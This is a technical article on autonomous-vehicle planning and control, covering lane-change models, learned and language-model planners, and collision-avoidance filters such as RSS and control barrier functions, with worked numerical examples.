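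MOBIL also depends on detecting the follower. In highway-env, the safety check always passes if the target lane is empty behind the ego vehicle. PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works*, which documents the traffic simulator Vissim, instead has automated cars allow for a fast vehicle that may be just beyond sensor range. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, a car approaching at 160 km/h closes the gap by 63 metres while braking at 3 m/s² to match its speed, and by another 19 metres if the approaching driver takes a second to react. The ego vehicle's rear sensors would need a range of at least 82 metres.

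### Moving the car across

The simplest way to carry out a lane change is to give the steering controller the centre of the new lane as its reference line. The Farama Foundation's controller code does this, so the cross-track error jumps from zero to 3.5 metres in one step. At 25 m/s, the nested controller from the previous section responds by aiming 13.5 degrees away from the lane's direction and turning at 1.2 radians a second. This requires a sideways acceleration of 29 m/s², about three times gravity, which the simulated car can reach because its tyres never slip.

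Lower gains help only partly. With the speed-scaled gains from the previous section's example, the same shift would start with a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s². Tyres can handle that, but the acceleration would arrive all at once and the car would overshoot the new centre line by 27 centimetres. If the program calculates the derivative from successive errors, the sudden change in error also drives the steering to its limit.

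Limiting how fast the reference line moves sideways solves most of this. If the line moves at 1 m/s, highway-env's gains produce a peak acceleration of 1.2 m/s² instead of 29, and the lane change takes 3.5 seconds plus about a second to settle. This is better than limiting how fast the steering angle can change, because a steering limit acts inside the feedback loop, where it adds delay and can make the car weave.

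A smooth path has no abrupt start or end. For a sideways shift $W$ over a duration $D$, a common choice is the fifth-degree polynomial

$$y(t) = W\left(10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5\right), \qquad \tau = t/D$$

The sideways speed and acceleration are both zero at each end. The acceleration peaks at $5.77\,W/D^2$, so halving the duration quadruples it. For a shift of 3.5 metres:

| Duration | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak jerk | Road used at 25 m/s |
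|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.1 m/s² | 26 m/s³ | 50 m |
| 3 s | 2.2 m/s² | 7.8 m/s³ | 75 m |
| 4 s | 1.3 m/s² | 3.3 m/s³ | 100 m |
| 5 s | 0.8 m/s² | 1.7 m/s³ | 125 m |
| 6 s | 0.6 m/s² | 1.0 m/s³ | 150 m |

On a bend, following the road requires a further lateral acceleration, which is 1.25 m/s² at 25 m/s and a radius of 500 metres.

The steering controller should receive the path's curvature as feedforward. Without it, the example gains would let the car fall almost 0.9 metres behind the four-second path, which is half the distance to the lane line.

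A smooth lane-change curve can still be too short for the car's speed. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, place a target point in the new lane 10 metres from the car and draw a cubic spline towards it. At the study's top speed of 25 m/s, the car covers 10 metres in 0.4 seconds. A cubic curve that completed a 3.5-metre shift in that distance would need about 130 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so the car could not follow it. The distance to the target point should grow with speed.

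### When the leader changes

A lane change also affects the speed controller, because the IDM's gap and speed difference are suddenly measured to a different vehicle. Suppose a car at 25 m/s moves in 15 metres behind a new leader travelling at the same speed. With the original parameter values, the IDM acceleration drops to −5.2 m/s² in a single time step. MOBIL would normally reject such a change because it brings no benefit, but a learned planner, or a car that must reach its exit, might make it.

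The opposite error is to drop the old leader too early. In the lorry example, the ego vehicle would switch from braking at 0.67 m/s² to accelerating at 0.50 m/s² while still directly behind the lorry. The usual remedy is to calculate the ego vehicle's acceleration behind the leader in each lane and use the lower value, as highway-env does. On the four-second path, a car 1.9 metres wide straddles the lane line from about 1.4 to 2.6 seconds, so the software should keep tracking the old leader until at least 2.6 seconds.

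Tracking both leaders does not soften the braking for the new one. It only brings that braking forward to the start of the manoeuvre. There are two ways to soften it:

- Kesting and colleagues' enhanced IDM would give −1.7 m/s² in the 15-metre example instead of −5.2.
- Hoel and colleagues set the time headway $T$ to the actual time gap when a lane change takes place. Here that is 0.6 seconds, and the IDM with its original values then gives −0.4 m/s².

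If the software resets $T$, it also has to raise $T$ again afterwards, or the car will keep following at 0.6 seconds. Limiting how quickly the acceleration can change also helps, but only when the car is easing off the brakes, since the limit would otherwise delay an emergency stop.

### When to abort

After a lane change begins, another car may speed up or head for the same gap. Whether the ego vehicle should return to its original lane depends on how far it has moved. On the four-second path, it is moving sideways at 1.6 m/s when its centre reaches the lane line. If it aborts there and slows its sideways motion at 2 m/s², it travels another 0.7 metres into the new lane before it starts to move back. If it aborts within about 1.1 seconds of starting, it can turn back without touching the line, ignoring delays in the steering.

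PTV Group's model follows the same logic. While all the tyres are in the original lane, the program repeats its checks at every time step and aborts the change if any condition for it no longer holds. Once a tyre is in the new lane, the program aborts only if there is a reason to and the car can return. The old lane may no longer have room, which is another reason to keep tracking the cars there.

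highway-env has a narrower rule. A car aborts if another vehicle is moving into the same lane ahead of it and is closer than the IDM's desired gap. Only the car behind gives way, so the two don't both turn back. But the code never repeats the MOBIL test during the change, so a fast car coming up from behind will not stop it.

As a practical rule, the car should turn back if the safety test fails before the tyres reach the line. If the test fails after the midpoint, the car should finish the change and adjust its speed to manage the gaps. Between those points, it should return only if the old lane is still clear. The test for aborting should be somewhat looser than the test for starting, or small measurement errors will make the car swerve back and forth.

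### Learned decisions above the same controllers

A learned planner can replace MOBIL without changing the controllers below it. Hoel and colleagues combined a neural network with a tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one. Every 0.75 seconds their planner picks a lane change or a new cruise-control setting, and the IDM controls the speed. During a lane change, the planner can only continue or return to the original lane.

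They tested it with a simulated lorry that started in the leftmost of four lanes and had to reach an exit on the right within a kilometre. It succeeded in all 100 runs, while a version of MOBIL that moved right whenever the safety test allowed succeeded in 54. In one run, the lorry could reach the exit only by slowing down first and changing lanes behind the other traffic. MOBIL cannot plan this manoeuvre because it compares accelerations at a single moment.

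Most of the improvement came from planning ahead. The neural network alone reached the exit in 14% of runs, and the tree search alone in 70%. The search predicted the other cars' movements with the same IDM and MOBIL equations that drove them, an advantage it would not have on a real road.

Yildirim, Mozaffari and colleagues use a simpler arrangement, in which a network chooses whether to move left, move right or stay in the lane, and a variant of the IDM sets the speed. They found that adding predictions of other drivers' lane changes reduced collisions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues use the same three choices, with the IDM for speed and PID for tracking. Their IDM headway is 0.6 seconds, below the range that ISO recommends for cruise control.

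Language models can fill the same role. *HighwayLLM* (Yildirim, Dagda and Fallah, 2024) tried two designs using motorway traffic recorded in Germany. In the first, a reinforcement-learning model chose the manoeuvre and the language model produced the next three positions for a PID controller to follow. In the second, both models chose the manoeuvre independently, and the car changed lanes only if they agreed.

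| Arrangement | Average collisions | Average speed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning and IDM | 3.84 | 101 km/h | 0.002 s |
| language model plans the path | 2.0 | 121 km/h | 6.79 s |
| both models must agree, with IDM | 0.28 | 111 km/h | 2.89 s |

Requiring agreement cut collisions by more than 90% without slowing the car. Some of the benefit may come from fewer lane changes, since any disagreement kept the car in its lane. This version computes too slowly for use in a real car. At 111 km/h, the car travels 89 metres during the 2.89 seconds of computing, and a follower closing at 5 m/s shortens the gap by 14 metres.

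Replacing MOBIL also removes its safety test unless the developers add it back. The IDM reacts only to the vehicle ahead, and the steering controller follows its path regardless of vehicles alongside, so neither protects the driver behind in the new lane. Hoel and colleagues therefore filter the planner's options before it chooses, removing any lane change that would force the ego vehicle or the new follower to brake too hard.

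## Deciding what the learned planner may ask for

Hoel and colleagues built a planner that could request only a lane change or a new cruise-control setting. Other learned planners send a target speed, a list of positions or the pedal and steering commands themselves. This choice of interface determines which of the planner's mistakes affect how the car drives. A narrow interface lets the controller correct some of them, but it also rules out manoeuvres the car may need.

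| The planner sends | The controller can still block | The planner must answer | Manoeuvres ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| a manoeuvre from a menu | running into the leader, if the IDM sets the speed; otherwise nothing | about once a second | anything off the menu, sometimes even a full stop |
| IDM parameters | running into the leader, within the limits of the brakes | every few seconds, since the old values keep working | swerving, or speeding up to escape a car behind |
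| waypoints | steering and acceleration beyond set limits | before the usable points run out | reversing, if the tracker computes speed from the spacing of the points |
| pedal and steering commands | nothing | at every control step | none |

### Choosing from a menu

In highway-env, the planner chooses among five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down and carry on. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* that the simulator's proportional and proportional-derivative controllers carry out these actions. The planner therefore cannot turn the wheel too far. It can still move into an occupied lane or speed up behind a slow lorry, because neither controller takes other vehicles into account.

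Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, used this menu with speed levels of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 m/s and one decision a second. Slowing down has no effect at 20 m/s, and they warn the language model in its prompt that braking is impossible. If the traffic ahead stops and the neighbouring lanes are full, no action on the menu prevents a crash. If each decision lowers the speed by one level, a car at 40 m/s needs four decisions to slow to 20 m/s and covers at least 90 metres before the fourth.

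HighwayLLM gives its planner fewer options (left, right or keep lane) and leaves speed to the IDM, with a standstill gap of 10 metres. The planner cannot request more speed, and the car can brake for the car ahead at any time. However, the simulation hides steering errors because it models the car as a point that accelerates sideways and forwards independently, so the car can slide into the next lane without turning. Yildirim and colleagues report that the language model's waypoints were inaccurate at the start of a lane change, and a real car would have to steer through those points.

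Language models are often too slow to make even one decision a second. Zeng and colleagues compared ADRD with DiLu, which queries a language model for every decision, and with a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average time each drove safely over 20 runs.

| Planner | Time per decision | Safe driving, normal traffic | Safe driving, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
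| reinforcement learning | 0.0002 s | 10.9 s | 5.5 s |
| DiLu | 12.4 to 14.3 s | 23.0 s | 10.1 s |
| ADRD | under 0.000001 s | 25.2 s | 13.6 s |

At 25 m/s, a real car would travel more than 300 metres while DiLu computed one answer. ADRD avoids this delay by using the language model only before the drive, to write a Python function that then drives the car. One copy of the model writes driving tactics in words, a second turns them into the function, and a third reads each crash record and suggests fixes. Engineers can read and edit the function, although this gets harder as traffic gets denser. For an aggressive driving style, its decision tree grew from 10 levels in light traffic to 34 in heavier traffic. ADRD's comparison with reinforcement learning is weak because the reinforcement learning network had only 90,000 training steps.

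A menu also does not correct excessive caution. Anvar and colleagues had two small language models pick from the five actions and told them to drive at about 30 m/s when safe. On a motorway task, Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94 of 100 runs, but it never changed lanes, and its speed score corresponds to an average of 20.5 m/s, barely above the simulator's minimum. A reinforcement-learning planner avoided collisions in 79 runs, averaged 26.4 m/s and changed lanes 3.6 times per run.

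Anvar and colleagues attribute much of the language models' safety to the simulator, in which a car at minimum speed interacts little with the surrounding traffic. The other model, Qwen3-14B, drove faster in a merging task, at about 25.6 m/s, and avoided collisions in just 31 runs. In another case, both models chose to slow down when a collision was one second away in their own lane and four seconds away in the lane to the right, although the prompt told them to change lanes in such a situation. A collision rate from this interface is not very informative without the speed and the number of lane changes.

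### Setting the IDM's parameters

A planner can instead adjust the parameters of the formula that controls the car. *CoMAL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2024) lets language models set each automated car's desired speed $v_0$, maximum acceleration $a$ and standstill gap $s_0$. The time headway $T$, the comfortable deceleration $b$ and the exponent stay fixed. The models first exchange messages to agree on a plan, such as forming a queue with one car at the front, and then each chooses values for its own car. If an answer is late, the car keeps using the old values and still brakes for the car ahead.

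Fixing $T$ prevents the planner from choosing to tailgate at speed, but the three adjustable parameters need limits too. A sudden cut in $v_0$ causes hard braking even on an empty road. Changing $s_0$ has a milder effect when the car is moving. With the ACC values from the tuning section, a car following at 20 m/s would brake at only 0.7 m/s² if $s_0$ jumped from 2 to 10 metres. But if the car is standing 2 metres behind its leader, any increase in $s_0$ can bring back the reversing problem.

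Lowering $a$ carries a risk that is easier to miss. A planner might lower it to start more smoothly, but $a$ also multiplies the braking when the gap is too small. Suppose the car is following at its equilibrium gap at 20 m/s when another car cuts in at the same speed and halves the gap. The car brakes at 3.7 m/s² with $a$ = 1.4 m/s², but at only 0.8 m/s² with $a$ = 0.3 m/s².

Yao and colleagues tested CoMAL on a ring road, a figure-eight with a crossing, and a motorway with an on-ramp. They report that performance generally improved as the share of automated cars grew, and that it was better than that of the simulated human drivers. None of these tests involved steering decisions. A planner that controls only IDM parameters cannot swerve around an obstacle or overtake.

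A target speed can work in the same way if the program uses it as $v_0$, because the IDM then computes every acceleration. Another design sends the target speed to a simple speed controller and overrides it only when a collision is near, so changes in the planner's requests pass almost directly to the car.

### Twenty-two language-model drivers on a ring

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre circle at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the road. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, August 2026) reported a simulated version with a language model driving each car.

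The model, GLM-4-Flash, received the car's speed, the gap, the leader's speed and brake light, and a five-second history. Every 0.5 seconds it returned its reasoning and a speed change of up to 2 m/s in either direction. The program divided this change by 0.5 seconds to get an acceleration, so a request for an extra 0.5 m/s became 1 m/s². A 300-second run needed 13,200 answers and took an estimated 10 to 15 hours to compute.

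Strong waves formed, and the cars averaged 5.44 m/s with a standard deviation of 2.12 m/s. Cars driven by the plain IDM averaged 7.81 m/s with almost no variation. Qi and Guan then ran six control experiments to test other explanations.

| What drove the 22 cars | Standard deviation of speed |
|---|---|
| language model | 2.12 m/s |
| plain IDM | under 0.001 m/s |
| IDM with random accelerations | 0.157 m/s |
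| IDM with random accelerations that persist for a while | 0.366 m/s |
| IDM with a different $T$ and $s_0$ for each car | under 0.001 m/s |
| IDM with a 0.5-second delay | under 0.001 m/s |
| optimal velocity model, worst run | 0.035 m/s |
| language model with less random sampling | 1.97 m/s |

The last row shows the effect of lowering the model's sampling temperature, which sets how randomly it picks words, from 0.6 to 0.1. Raising it to 0.9 also made little difference.

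The requests in the decision logs were inconsistent. Ten seconds into one run, three cars were travelling at 8.3 m/s with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres, and all were slowly closing on the cars ahead. Two requested a reduction of 0.1 m/s, while the one with the smallest gap requested an increase of 0.5 m/s. In 18% of decision rounds, at least two cars in similar situations made opposite requests. Qi and Guan argue that these differences gradually narrow some gaps until a car brakes hard, which starts a wave.

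The controls make ordinary noise and delay unlikely explanations, but none of them tests a simple formula through the same controller as the language model. In the first five, a formula drives the cars continuously, while the language model sends a new value only every half second, through a different controller. Sending a simple formula's requests through that controller would show how much of the variation comes from the language model. Qi and Guan also point out that no test requires all the models to use the same target speed.

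### How many such drivers it takes

Qi and Guan also mixed language-model cars with IDM cars and varied the number of cars on the ring. The threshold in the table is the midpoint of the change from free flow to waves.

| Cars on the ring | Cars per kilometre | Average gap | Share of language-model cars at which waves appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.5 | 18.5 m | none, even at 100% |
| 14 | 60.9 | 11.9 m | about 79% (11 cars) |
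| 18 | 78.3 | 8.3 m | about 50% (9 cars) |
| 22 | 95.7 | 6.0 m | about 23% (5 cars) |

With 22 cars on the ring, congestion became abruptly more common as the number of language-model cars increased, occurring in 3 of 10 runs with four, 6 of 11 with five and all 10 with six. Larger gaps help because they give small differences in speed more room to even out before any car has to brake hard.

These shares do not transfer directly to a road. On a ring, a wave returns to the cars that started it, here after about 44 seconds. When Qi and Guan doubled the ring to 460 metres at the highest density, none of three runs with 27% language-model cars became congested, although speeds still varied by 0.75 to 1.12 m/s. On the shorter ring, all 10 runs with that share did.

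The cars also had a time headway of 0.3 seconds, far below the ISO range's minimum of 0.8 seconds. Without such a short headway, they could not have driven near 30 km/h so close together. With a headway of 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 2 metres, 22 IDM cars on this ring would settle at about 2.6 m/s. The short headway also affects stability. According to the string-stability formula, IDM cars with the experiment's values damp disturbances at the ring's normal speed but amplify them below about 3 m/s, so they do little to dissolve a queue once it forms.

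### What the safety layer did

The paper's abstract describes the IDM as a hard clamp against collisions. The supplementary methods describe something more complicated:

- Normally, the requested acceleration passes through with limits on braking and on how quickly it can change.
- Below 2.2 m/s, fixed rules for pulling away replace the request.
- If the gap is below 2.5 metres and shrinking, the IDM takes over when its acceleration is lower than the requested one.
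- If the gap is below 3 metres and closing faster than 2 m/s, or a collision is less than 2 seconds away, an emergency rule raises the braking limit to 8 m/s².
- If the gap falls below 0.2 metres, a separate rule limits the speed to 0.5 m/s.

As described, the emergency rule permits hard braking but does not cause it, because the program still applies the model's own request, which cannot exceed 4 m/s². The description also conflicts with Qi and Guan's explanation of how waves start. They attribute the first hard braking in one run to the IDM, at a gap of 4.35 metres, but under these rules the IDM should not act until the gap is below 2.5 metres. Either the description is incomplete or something else caused the braking.

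In one comparison, a run with the full collision-avoidance layer had no collisions and a speed variation of 2.11 m/s. A softer version had 84 collisions and a variation of 1.98 m/s, and a minimal version had 7,848 collisions and a variation of 3.00 m/s. The full layer prevented collisions but made traffic no smoother than the softer version did, so a team that adds collision avoidance beneath a learned planner still has to test for traffic waves.

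It is unknown how often such waves would occur with other planners, because the experiment used one small model and one Chinese prompt. The prompt told the drivers that precise speed was unnecessary and that they didn't have to brake every time the leader's brake light came on. A different model or prompt could give steadier requests.

Qi and Guan suggest, but did not test, that CoMAL's design would be less vulnerable because the IDM would smooth the model's changes before they reached the car. With their parameters at 7.81 m/s, changing $v_0$ by 0.5 m/s would alter the acceleration by 0.5 to 0.65 m/s², a useful but not large reduction from the 1 m/s² when the request goes straight to the car. The IDM may help more by continuing to respond to the leader between requests. CoMAL's own results can't show whether its design is less vulnerable, because it also used different models and let the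 cars communicate.

### Sending waypoints

Waypoints let a planner choose both the path and the speed, so it can steer around a parked van or creep into a junction. They also allow mistakes that the other two interfaces prevent, such as a path that crosses a kerb or requires a tighter turn than the tyres allow. Small position errors can also matter, because with points a tenth of a second apart, an error of 5 centimetres in the average spacing changes the desired speed by 0.5 m/s.

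The tracking controller can limit the steering angle and the acceleration, but it cannot detect whether the path is clear. If the IDM runs alongside it, the car can use the lower of their two accelerations. The car will then brake for a leader the planner has missed, as long as other software identifies that leader.

The planner can run less often than the controller because each list covers some time ahead. Suppose the list covers four seconds and the controller steers towards a point 1.4 seconds ahead. If no new list arrives, the controller can follow the old one for another 2.6 seconds. At 20 m/s the car covers 52 metres in that time, and its steering does not respond to a pedestrian who has stepped out since the list was produced.

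The tracker also limits which plans the car can carry out. Bench2Drive's controller calculates speed from the distance between points, which is never negative, so it would treat a plan to reverse as a plan to drive forwards. A car blocked by a broken-down lorry could therefore not back up and go around it.

### Sending pedal and steering commands

A planner that outputs the controls directly can use everything the car can do. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to do this with reinforcement learning. At every step, the network receives a bird's-eye image drawn from the simulator's exact data and chooses an action. This takes 8 milliseconds in CARLA, where steps are 50 milliseconds apart, and 14 milliseconds in nuPlan.

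No controller underneath corrects a bad command, so safety depends on what the network learned. An earlier design rewarded the network for standing still at red lights, and some versions learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Jaeger and colleagues instead reward progress along the route, reduce the reward for lesser violations such as speeding, and end the run after a collision. Their network drives well in simulation, but it sometimes misses motorway exits, and other cars hit it from behind in scenarios where someone runs a red light. They set loose limits on comfort because they had no human reference for CARLA's vehicle physics, and they have not shown that the driving transfers to a real car.

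Direct control has also become harder to evaluate, because several recent benchmarks accept only waypoints. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by calculating where the commands would take the car. The network outputs a sequence of throttle, brake and steering values. The program converts these into accelerations and wheel angles, runs them through the kinematic bicycle model and records the position after each half-second step. The benchmark can then score those positions as waypoints.

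The conversion also improves training. Networks of this kind usually learn to match an expert's pedal and steering values, which penalises a steering error equally at every speed. In the bicycle model with a 2.9-metre wheelbase, a steering error of 0.01 radians moves the car about 4 centimetres sideways in one second at 5 m/s, but 69 centimetres at 20 m/s. Comparing positions weights each error by how far it moves the car. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues found that position errors tracked success in closed-loop driving better than command errors did.

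On ten of Bench2Drive's hardest routes, the bicycle model raised the Driving Scores of two camera-based networks, CIL++ (from 43.6 to 62.8) and MILE (from 51.7 to 67.7). The best version of each network was chosen on those same routes, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

A second motion model, in which the network controls how quickly the curve tightens, did better for CIL++ (66.9) and worse for MILE (58.6). This model assumes the car is driving straight at the start of every prediction, which is a poor assumption in the middle of a bend.

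Physical constraints mattered most when errors could build up. On NAVSIM's easier test, where traffic does not react to the car, a learned conversion without a vehicle model scored slightly higher for CIL++ than the bicycle model did, at 84.5 against 83.3. On the harder test, where the car's plan affects what happens next, the bicycle model scored 27.3 and the learned conversion 21.0. The best camera-based waypoint planner in that comparison scored 23.1.

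The same calculation could make direct control easier to supervise. If the network outputs several seconds of commands at once, a program can turn them into a path and compare it with the map and surrounding traffic before the car carries out the first command. The predicted path would still not account for tyre slip, so the check would need a wider margin in fast bends.

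## Checking and overriding a request before it reaches the wheels

A learned planner can request a dangerous action, and the controllers below it will mostly carry it out. Engineers therefore add a safety filter, a program that checks requests against a stated safety condition and changes or rejects any that fail. If no request passes, the car takes a fallback action, usually braking. Filters range from one line of code to a second driving system.

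### Taking the lower acceleration

The simplest filter runs the IDM alongside the planner and uses the lower of the two accelerations:

$$a = \min(a_{\text{planner}},\, a_{\text{IDM}})$$

Suppose the car is 25 metres behind its leader, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the planner requests an acceleration of 1 m/s². With the ACC values from the tuning section, the IDM gives −1.1 m/s², so the car brakes. If the planner instead requests braking at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian, that request passes unchanged.

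This rule can only slow the car down. It doesn't correct steering or stop a planner from braking for shadows. It prevents the car from speeding up behind a slow lorry to match the next lane's speed before moving over. After a cut-in, the car brakes as sharply as the plain IDM would, so the enhanced IDM is a better choice for the second input.

The rule also uses the IDM's definition of a sufficient gap, which depends on the time headway $T$. Engineers choose $T$ partly for comfort and road capacity, and the formula doesn't compare the gap with the distance the car needs to stop.

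### The RSS distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes that comparison. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The calculation assumes that the rear car responds as late and as weakly as the rules allow:

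$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms cover the response time $\rho$, when the rear car may still be accelerating at $a_{\max}$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the third term is its stopping distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking at $b_{\max}$. A negative result means any gap is enough.

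For two cars at 20 m/s, with a 1-second response, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, this gives 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The table shows how much the distance depends on these assumptions.

| Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
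| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

At this speed, the IDM with its original values settles 36.4 metres behind its leader. Under the assumptions in the first row, a car that close would hit the stopped leader at 12.7 m/s, while under those in the last row it has almost three times the gap it needs. An IDM gap therefore doesn't guarantee safety, whereas an RSS distance does as long as its assumptions hold. If the leader runs into a stationary lorry, it stops in far less than the 25 metres the formula allows for, and the required gap rises to as much as 81.5 metres.

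*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the method, explains that each rule pairs such a condition with a proper response. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit during the response time, but must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies rules of this kind for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

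### What strict distances cost

A strict minimum distance reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. With 5-metre cars at 20 m/s, gaps of 56.5 metres allow about 1,170 cars an hour in a lane, compared with 1,740 for the IDM's gaps. Other drivers will also move into gaps that long, and each cut-in triggers the proper response. According to the introduction to RSS, these responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

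The drawback also appears in simulation. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested RSS with the first row's values as a filter for SparseDriveV2, a learned planner that drives from camera images. The tests used Fail2Drive, a benchmark of short CARLA routes with rare hazards. Across 160 routes, the filter reduced the share completed without a serious infraction from 63.8% to 55.6%, but raised the Driving Score from 66.7 to 69.5.

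However, this did not test RSS alone. A braking request took effect only if it scored higher than the planner's own trajectory, and the score rewarded progress as well as safety, so the setup did not enforce the RSS condition. In one run with animals crossing the road, RSS requested braking, but the planner's trajectory scored higher and the car hit the animals.

Braking can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the filtered car and another car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the following driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the filtered car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at 10 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the follower stops in time. RSS assigns responsibility to the rear car in both cases, but passengers can still be hurt in the collision.

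A comfort controller that starts braking to open the gap well before it reaches the RSS distance will rarely trigger the filter. When the filter does act, it can use the mildest braking that still restores safety. The IDM would need a time headway of 2.5 seconds, which is above the ISO range for cruise control, to settle at 56.5 metres at this speed.

### Putting the RSS distance inside the IDM

Yildirim and colleagues combined the two approaches in the 2022 motorway planner from the section on lane changes. They kept the IDM's acceleration equation but replaced its desired gap with

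$$s^* = \max\left(s_0,\; v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v + \rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\text{safe}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The response time is 0.25 seconds, the maximum acceleration 3 m/s², the car's own braking 4 m/s², the leader's braking 5 m/s², the minimum gap 5 metres and the desired speed 130 km/h. Taking the maximum also removes the sign problem that makes an unmodified IDM brake behind a faster leader.

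With both cars at 20 m/s, the desired gap is 18.9 metres and the following car settles at a gap of 19.9 metres, so steady following satisfies the RSS condition under these assumptions. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5, the required distance rises to 33.9 metres and the steady gap is 14 metres too short.

The design also does not enforce the RSS proper response. If the gap shrinks to 18.9 metres, RSS requires braking at 4 m/s² after the response time. The modified IDM brakes at only 0.3 m/s², because it uses $s^*$ as a target gap rather than a limit. At equal speeds, its braking reaches 4 m/s² only when the gap is down to 12.6 metres. A team that wants the RSS guarantee still needs a separate check after the IDM.

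### Control barrier functions

An RSS check does nothing until the gap is too short, then demands hard braking. A control barrier function acts earlier by limiting how quickly the safety margin may shrink. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to cruise control with the margin

$$h = s - \tau v$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v$ the car's speed and $\tau$ the required time headway. The car is safe while $h$ is zero or more. To keep it there, the filter requires

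$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

With $\kappa$ = 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by up to 5 m/s and a margin of 1 metre by up to 0.5 m/s. At zero, it may not shrink at all. The gap changes at the rate $v_l - v$, where $v_l$ is the leader's speed, and the car's speed changes at the rate $u$, its acceleration. Substituting these gives an upper limit on acceleration:

$$u \le \frac{v_l - v + \kappa(s - \tau v)}{\tau}$$

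At every step, the program finds the acceleration that satisfies this condition and is closest to the request. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) writes this as minimising $(u - u_{\text{requested}})^2$ subject to the limit. With only one input, the answer is the lower of the request and the limit, a simplification that *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) also uses. This is the minimum rule again, with a different formula in place of the IDM.

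*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) sets $\tau$ to 1.8 seconds, following the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a leader at 15 m/s, the acceleration limit with $\kappa$ = 0.5 is (−5 + 2)/1.8 = −1.7 m/s². Any request above that becomes −1.7 m/s².

The limit has the same form as the linear model that Gunter and colleagues fitted to commercial cruise control, with $k_1 = \kappa/\tau$ and $k_2 = 1/\tau$. The string-stability condition for that model becomes $\kappa\tau + 2 \ge 2$, which always holds. So if there is no delay, the car does not amplify small disturbances while this filter controls it.

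### Where the barrier guarantee runs out

The guarantee assumes that the car can brake as hard as the limit requires. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 36 metres apart, and the leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². To maintain the headway, the car behind must brake at up to 6.0 m/s². If it can manage only 4 m/s², it violates the condition after 1.2 seconds and stops about 20 centimetres short of the leader. A delay of a few hundredths of a second would cause a collision.

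When the filter also includes a braking limit, there may be no acceleration that satisfies both conditions. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) simulated cruise control behind a braking vehicle and found that whether a solution exists depends heavily on parameters such as $\kappa$. Adjusting these parameters while driving kept the problem solvable in that example.

Errors in the vehicle model also reduce the margin. The 2016 robustness analysis shows that if the road slopes down by $\Delta\theta$ radians more than the program assumes, the gap may be up to $1.8g\,\Delta\theta/\kappa$ too short. For a 5% slope and $\kappa$ = 0.5, that is 1.8 metres. The choice of $h$ matters even more. In the sample-and-hold paper, the headway grows with speed, so the required gap is $1.8v^2$, or 871 metres at the target speed of 22 m/s. A filter that requires such a gap is useless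 on a real road, even if it satisfies its condition.

The method extends to steering. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, used a neural network to plan a trajectory and PID controllers to turn it into acceleration and steering commands. A final step changed both commands as little as possible, using a related method based on an ellipse around each nearby vehicle and its relative speed. Weights determined whether the correction favored braking or steering. Each vehicle adds one inequality, so in dense traffic there may be no command that satisfies them all.

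### Allowing small violations

A slack variable lets the program violate a condition slightly, for a penalty, so that a solution always exists. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one in the MPC beneath a small language model. The language model chooses whether to change left, change right or stay in lane. MPC then plans the next two seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, with barrier conditions for the leader and for cars alongside. The margin may shrink by at most 80% at each step.

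This is a loose limit. If the car closes at a steady 10 m/s, the margin shrinks by 2 metres per step, so the condition has no effect until the margin is below 2.5 metres. The filter can still brake earlier because MPC applies the condition to all ten predicted steps.

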